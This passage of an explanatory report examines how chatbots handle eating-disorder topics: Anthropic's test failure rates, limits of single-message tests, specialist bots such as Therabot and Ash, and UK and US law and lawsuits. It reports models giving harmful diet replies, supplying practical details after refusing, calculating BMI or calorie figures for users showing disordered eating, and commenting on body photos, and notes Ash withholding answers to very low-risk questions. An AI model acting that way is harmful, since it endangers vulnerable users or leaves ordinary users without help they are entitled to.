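| Claude Fable 5 | 2.1% | 0.4% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3.1% | 0.3% | 0.01% | 0.07% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 4.3% | 0.6% | 0% | 0% |

Without the system prompt, the models gave harmful replies roughly six to nine times as often. Anthropic encourages other developers to add similar instructions, but a user of a diet app can't easily tell whether its maker did.

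Anthropic describes Fable 5.1 as comparable to the previous version on these tests. Without the system prompt, though, its failure rate was about twice that of the previous version, and the margins of error do not overlap. On harmful requests in general, the company says that the model tended to refuse the explicit request and then give related practical details. Anthropic also says that it grades strictly and that many replies it marked as harmful discouraged the behaviour, so some of the failures may have been mild.

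The choice of questions probably explains much of the gap between these low failure rates and the much worse results that other researchers have reported. Anthropic's risky requests include some for dangerously low calorie targets or for ways to conceal restriction, which a model can recognise from the words alone. Its harmless set includes general questions about nutrition. If a person with anorexia asked one of these questions without mentioning the illness, it would look the same as an example from the harmless set, and the model would score well for helping.

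Tests that use single messages also miss what happens later in a conversation. In Anthropic's tests on suicide and self-harm, Sonnet 5 without the system prompt responded safely to 98.8% of single risky messages, but behaved appropriately throughout only 63% of longer conversations. In Anthropic's app, it did so in 90% of longer conversations. The longer test is stricter because one bad reply can fail the conversation. Sonnet 5 also sometimes recognised an early sign of distress but did not act on it several messages later.

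Anthropic publishes no such score for disordered eating. Its policy experts read longer conversations and describe what they notice. They found that Sonnet 5 was slightly more likely than its predecessor to bring up personal diet numbers unnecessarily, for example by calculating a user's BMI or energy needs. It also offered more behavioural suggestions after users disclosed disordered eating. But it was less likely to tell users it would always be there for them, a promise that could encourage people to depend on it.

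Fable 5.1 volunteered fewer personal numbers when users described bingeing or purging, but it still tended to calculate them for people who described restricting their food, usually to persuade them to eat more. A doctor might make the same argument, but the user may treat the number as a limit rather than a target. Claude's system prompt instructs it to avoid precise diet figures once a conversation shows signs of disordered eating, and this instruction reduced the behaviour.

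The experts also found that Fable 5.1 was more likely to comment on users' health based on photographs of their bodies. Such comments could encourage someone to keep sending pictures for approval and falsely reassure people whose eating disorder isn't visible. The system prompt reduced this tendency too.

These reviews show how a model goes wrong better than the percentages do, but nobody outside the company can tell from them how often it does. A score for longer conversations would help, particularly if outside clinicians wrote the cases and graded the replies. The results also do not cover Anthropic's newest model. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced it in November as the replacement for the model tested.

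### The case for specialist chatbots

A general-purpose chatbot has to help with almost any request, including requests for diets. Developers of a mental health chatbot can give it a narrower purpose, train it on therapeutic conversations, decide who should use it, and have staff check its responses. Users don't expect it to write weight-loss plans, so refusing to write them makes it only slightly less useful.

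The strongest evidence that a chatbot can help comes from the Therabot trial, which Nicholas Jacobson's team at Dartmouth College published in 2025 as *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment*. The 210 adults in the trial had depression or anxiety or were at high risk of an eating disorder. Among those at risk of an eating disorder, symptoms fell about 0.6 to 0.8 standard deviations more with Therabot than on the waiting list.

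The Therabot trial found a much larger effect than the Tessa trial, but the two had different participants and measures. Both were also weakened by comparing a chatbot only with a waiting list. The Therabot result applies to people at risk and may not apply to those with severe anorexia. Staff also monitored the conversations and stepped in when necessary, which would be expensive for a service with millions of users. The trial did not test the chatbot without staff, as a company might release it.

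Stamatis and colleagues, most of whom worked for Slingshot AI, found that the company's publicly available chatbot, Ash, gave fewer harmful replies about eating disorders than three OpenAI models. They used ten prompts about eating disorders, repeated each one 100 times, and had an LLM judge rate the replies. Their summary compares Ash with GPT-5.2, which gave harmful replies about six times as often, but the older GPT-5 gave them only about twice as often as Ash.

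With only ten prompts, Ash's average could be the same whether it failed occasionally on all of them or almost every time on one. The second pattern would be easier to fix, but more dangerous for anyone who asked that question.

Ash differed more clearly in how it ended its replies. It suggested ways to continue the conversation in 4.5% of its replies to the eating disorder prompts, compared with 65% for GPT-5 and 91% for GPT-5.2. Such suggestions can lead to more harmful advice when they follow a harmful answer. A low rate is not always better, though, because a suggestion after a good answer may keep someone talking who would otherwise have left.

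The study included no ordinary questions about food, so it does not show whether Ash achieved its low rate by being unhelpful. Its results on suicide suggest this is worth checking. When clinicians rated a question very low risk, the OpenAI models answered it directly every time, but Ash did so only about 5% of the time. A therapist might also respond to such a question with another question, but a student who only wanted a statistic would have to find it elsewhere.

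Designing a chatbot for people with eating disorders is not enough to protect them. The one that Choi and colleagues built sometimes supported dieting. Even a very good specialist chatbot can protect only the people who choose it, and someone who wants to lose weight and does not feel ill will probably ask the chatbot they already use.

### Legal duties

The UK's Online Safety Act 2023 puts content that encourages, promotes or gives instructions for an eating disorder in the most serious category of legal material that is harmful to children, along with pornography and content promoting suicide or self-harm. Since July 2025, social networks and other services that let users share content have had to prevent children from seeing this material. For adults, the Act relies mainly on filtering tools that the largest services must offer.

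Parliament wrote the Online Safety Act mainly for social networks and search engines, so whether it covers a chatbot depends on how the chatbot works. Ofcom, the regulator, has said that the Act covers sites where users make chatbots for other users, which would include publicly shared characters that promote anorexia. It also covers chatbots that search multiple websites. A chatbot that only composes its own answers for one person can fall outside the Act, even if it gives a child the same diet advice as a chatbot that is covered.

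In February 2026, the British government said it would extend the Act's duties on illegal content to all chatbots. That change alone would do little about eating disorders, because most pro-eating-disorder content is legal. To protect children from this content, the government would also need to extend the Act's duties on content harmful to children to all chatbots.

American states have concentrated on suicide and on "companion" chatbots, which simulate a relationship with the user. California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, requires operators of these chatbots to have a procedure for preventing content about suicide and self-harm and referring users to crisis services. People harmed by a violation can sue. The law does not list eating disorders, so a court would have to decide whether severe food restriction counts as self-harm.

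A stricter Californian bill, AB 1064, specifically mentioned disordered eating. It would have kept children away from companion chatbots that could foreseeably encourage it, among other harms. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in October 2025 because he thought it could amount to a ban on children using these products. The bill had the same weakness as a blanket refusal, since it is hard to guarantee that a chatbot able to discuss food will never say anything harmful about it.

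People can also sue without a special law. In 2022, the family of Alexis Spence sued Meta, alleging that Instagram's design had contributed to her eating disorder. Lawsuits against chatbot companies have mostly concerned suicide, but in December 2024 Texas families sued Character.AI, alleging that a 17-year-old boy began eating less, lost weight and harmed himself after he started using the app. They did not present an eating disorder as the main injury. Character.AI and Google, also a defendant, agreed in January 2026 to settle this and several other cases, so no jury decided whether the chatbot had caused the harm.

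Causation would be hard to prove in any such case, because many people are already ill when they ask for diets. But a chatbot leaves better evidence than a social media feed. The record of a conversation can show what the user disclosed, what the model advised and whether it continued after a warning sign. Companies may also find it harder to rely on the American law that generally protects platforms from liability for their users' posts, because a chatbot's answer comes from the company's own model.
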